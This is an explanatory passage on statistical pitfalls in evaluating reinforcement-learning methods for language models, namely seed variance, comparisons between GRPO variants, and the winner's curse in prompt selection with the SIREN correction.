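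*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a simpler method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same questions, and the simpler one was tuned. GRPO still led by 8 to 11 points, including when it had no more sampled answers to learn from than the simpler method.

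Differences between versions of GRPO are much harder to establish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two parts swapped. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four variants on school arithmetic problems with two seeds each. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The prompt mattered far more than the variant, since training more than doubled the model's accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples but barely helped when it contained only the question. One seed's result with the question-only prompt was seven times the other's.

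These last figures come from different training runs, which vary for more reasons than repeated evaluations of one model do. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) measures these two kinds of variation separately, with three training runs in one experiment and three evaluation seeds in another. Papers often report only evaluation seeds because repeating an evaluation takes little compute, but those results cannot show whether a second training run would succeed.

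Three training runs are too few to measure the variation between seeds precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one configuration that differed only in the seed. Their scores varied by more than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe, so those effects might be noise. The estimated standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation from 2.3 to 27.7.

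### Choosing the best of many prompts

Choosing a prompt or sampling setting by the same score that the paper reports is also tuning on the test set. If 11 temperatures were equally good and each was scored by its average over ten AIME runs, the highest score would be about 2.4 points too high.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a correction named SIREN. It starts after an automatic search has produced a shortlist of prompts, and it uses questions that the search has not seen:

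1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher-scoring prompts getting more.
3. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

A resampling method then gives a confidence interval that allows for luck in both halves. The weight of prompt k, whose score on the first half is sₖ, is

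qₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the rule favours the best prompts.

The clearest evidence of the winner's curse comes from a simulation with 500 questions in which every prompt was equally good. With 50 prompts, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average. About half of the nominal 95% confidence intervals lay entirely above the true value, and none lay below it.

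Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. They tuned the prompts at four budgets, using either random search or DSPy, which writes and tests prompts automatically. For each case they asked whether the tuned prompts beat the default one. The table shows how often the answer based on the winner's uncorrected score and the answer based on the corrected score each matched the answer based on their reference value.

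| Questions and search method | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Uncorrected scores led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning helped mostly after random search, and often when the tuned and default prompts were nearly tied. For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with the default prompt. With the best prompt from one DSPy search, it scored 21.4% before correction, which suggests that tuning helped, and 19.3% after correction, which suggests that it did not.

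However, most of that disagreement is about what the score should measure. The experiments used τ = 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, two prompts that score 40% and 30% get weights of 0.52 and 0.48. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is close to the shortlist's average score, whereas most users would deploy only the best prompt. When Zhang and colleagues chose Yi-1.5's best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, the chosen prompt averaged 21.1% over ten splits, still above the default.

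They also ran a fairer test, comparing each rule with its own target on fresh questions. The uncorrected and corrected scores each gave the right answer in 165 of 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points, respectively. Luck had inflated the winner's score very little in these experiments.

The earlier remedies also apply to prompts. Researchers can choose prompts and sampling settings on one set of questions and report scores on another, trying the same number of prompts and settings for every model. On AIME, they can tune on earlier years' problems and keep the latest year's for the final score.
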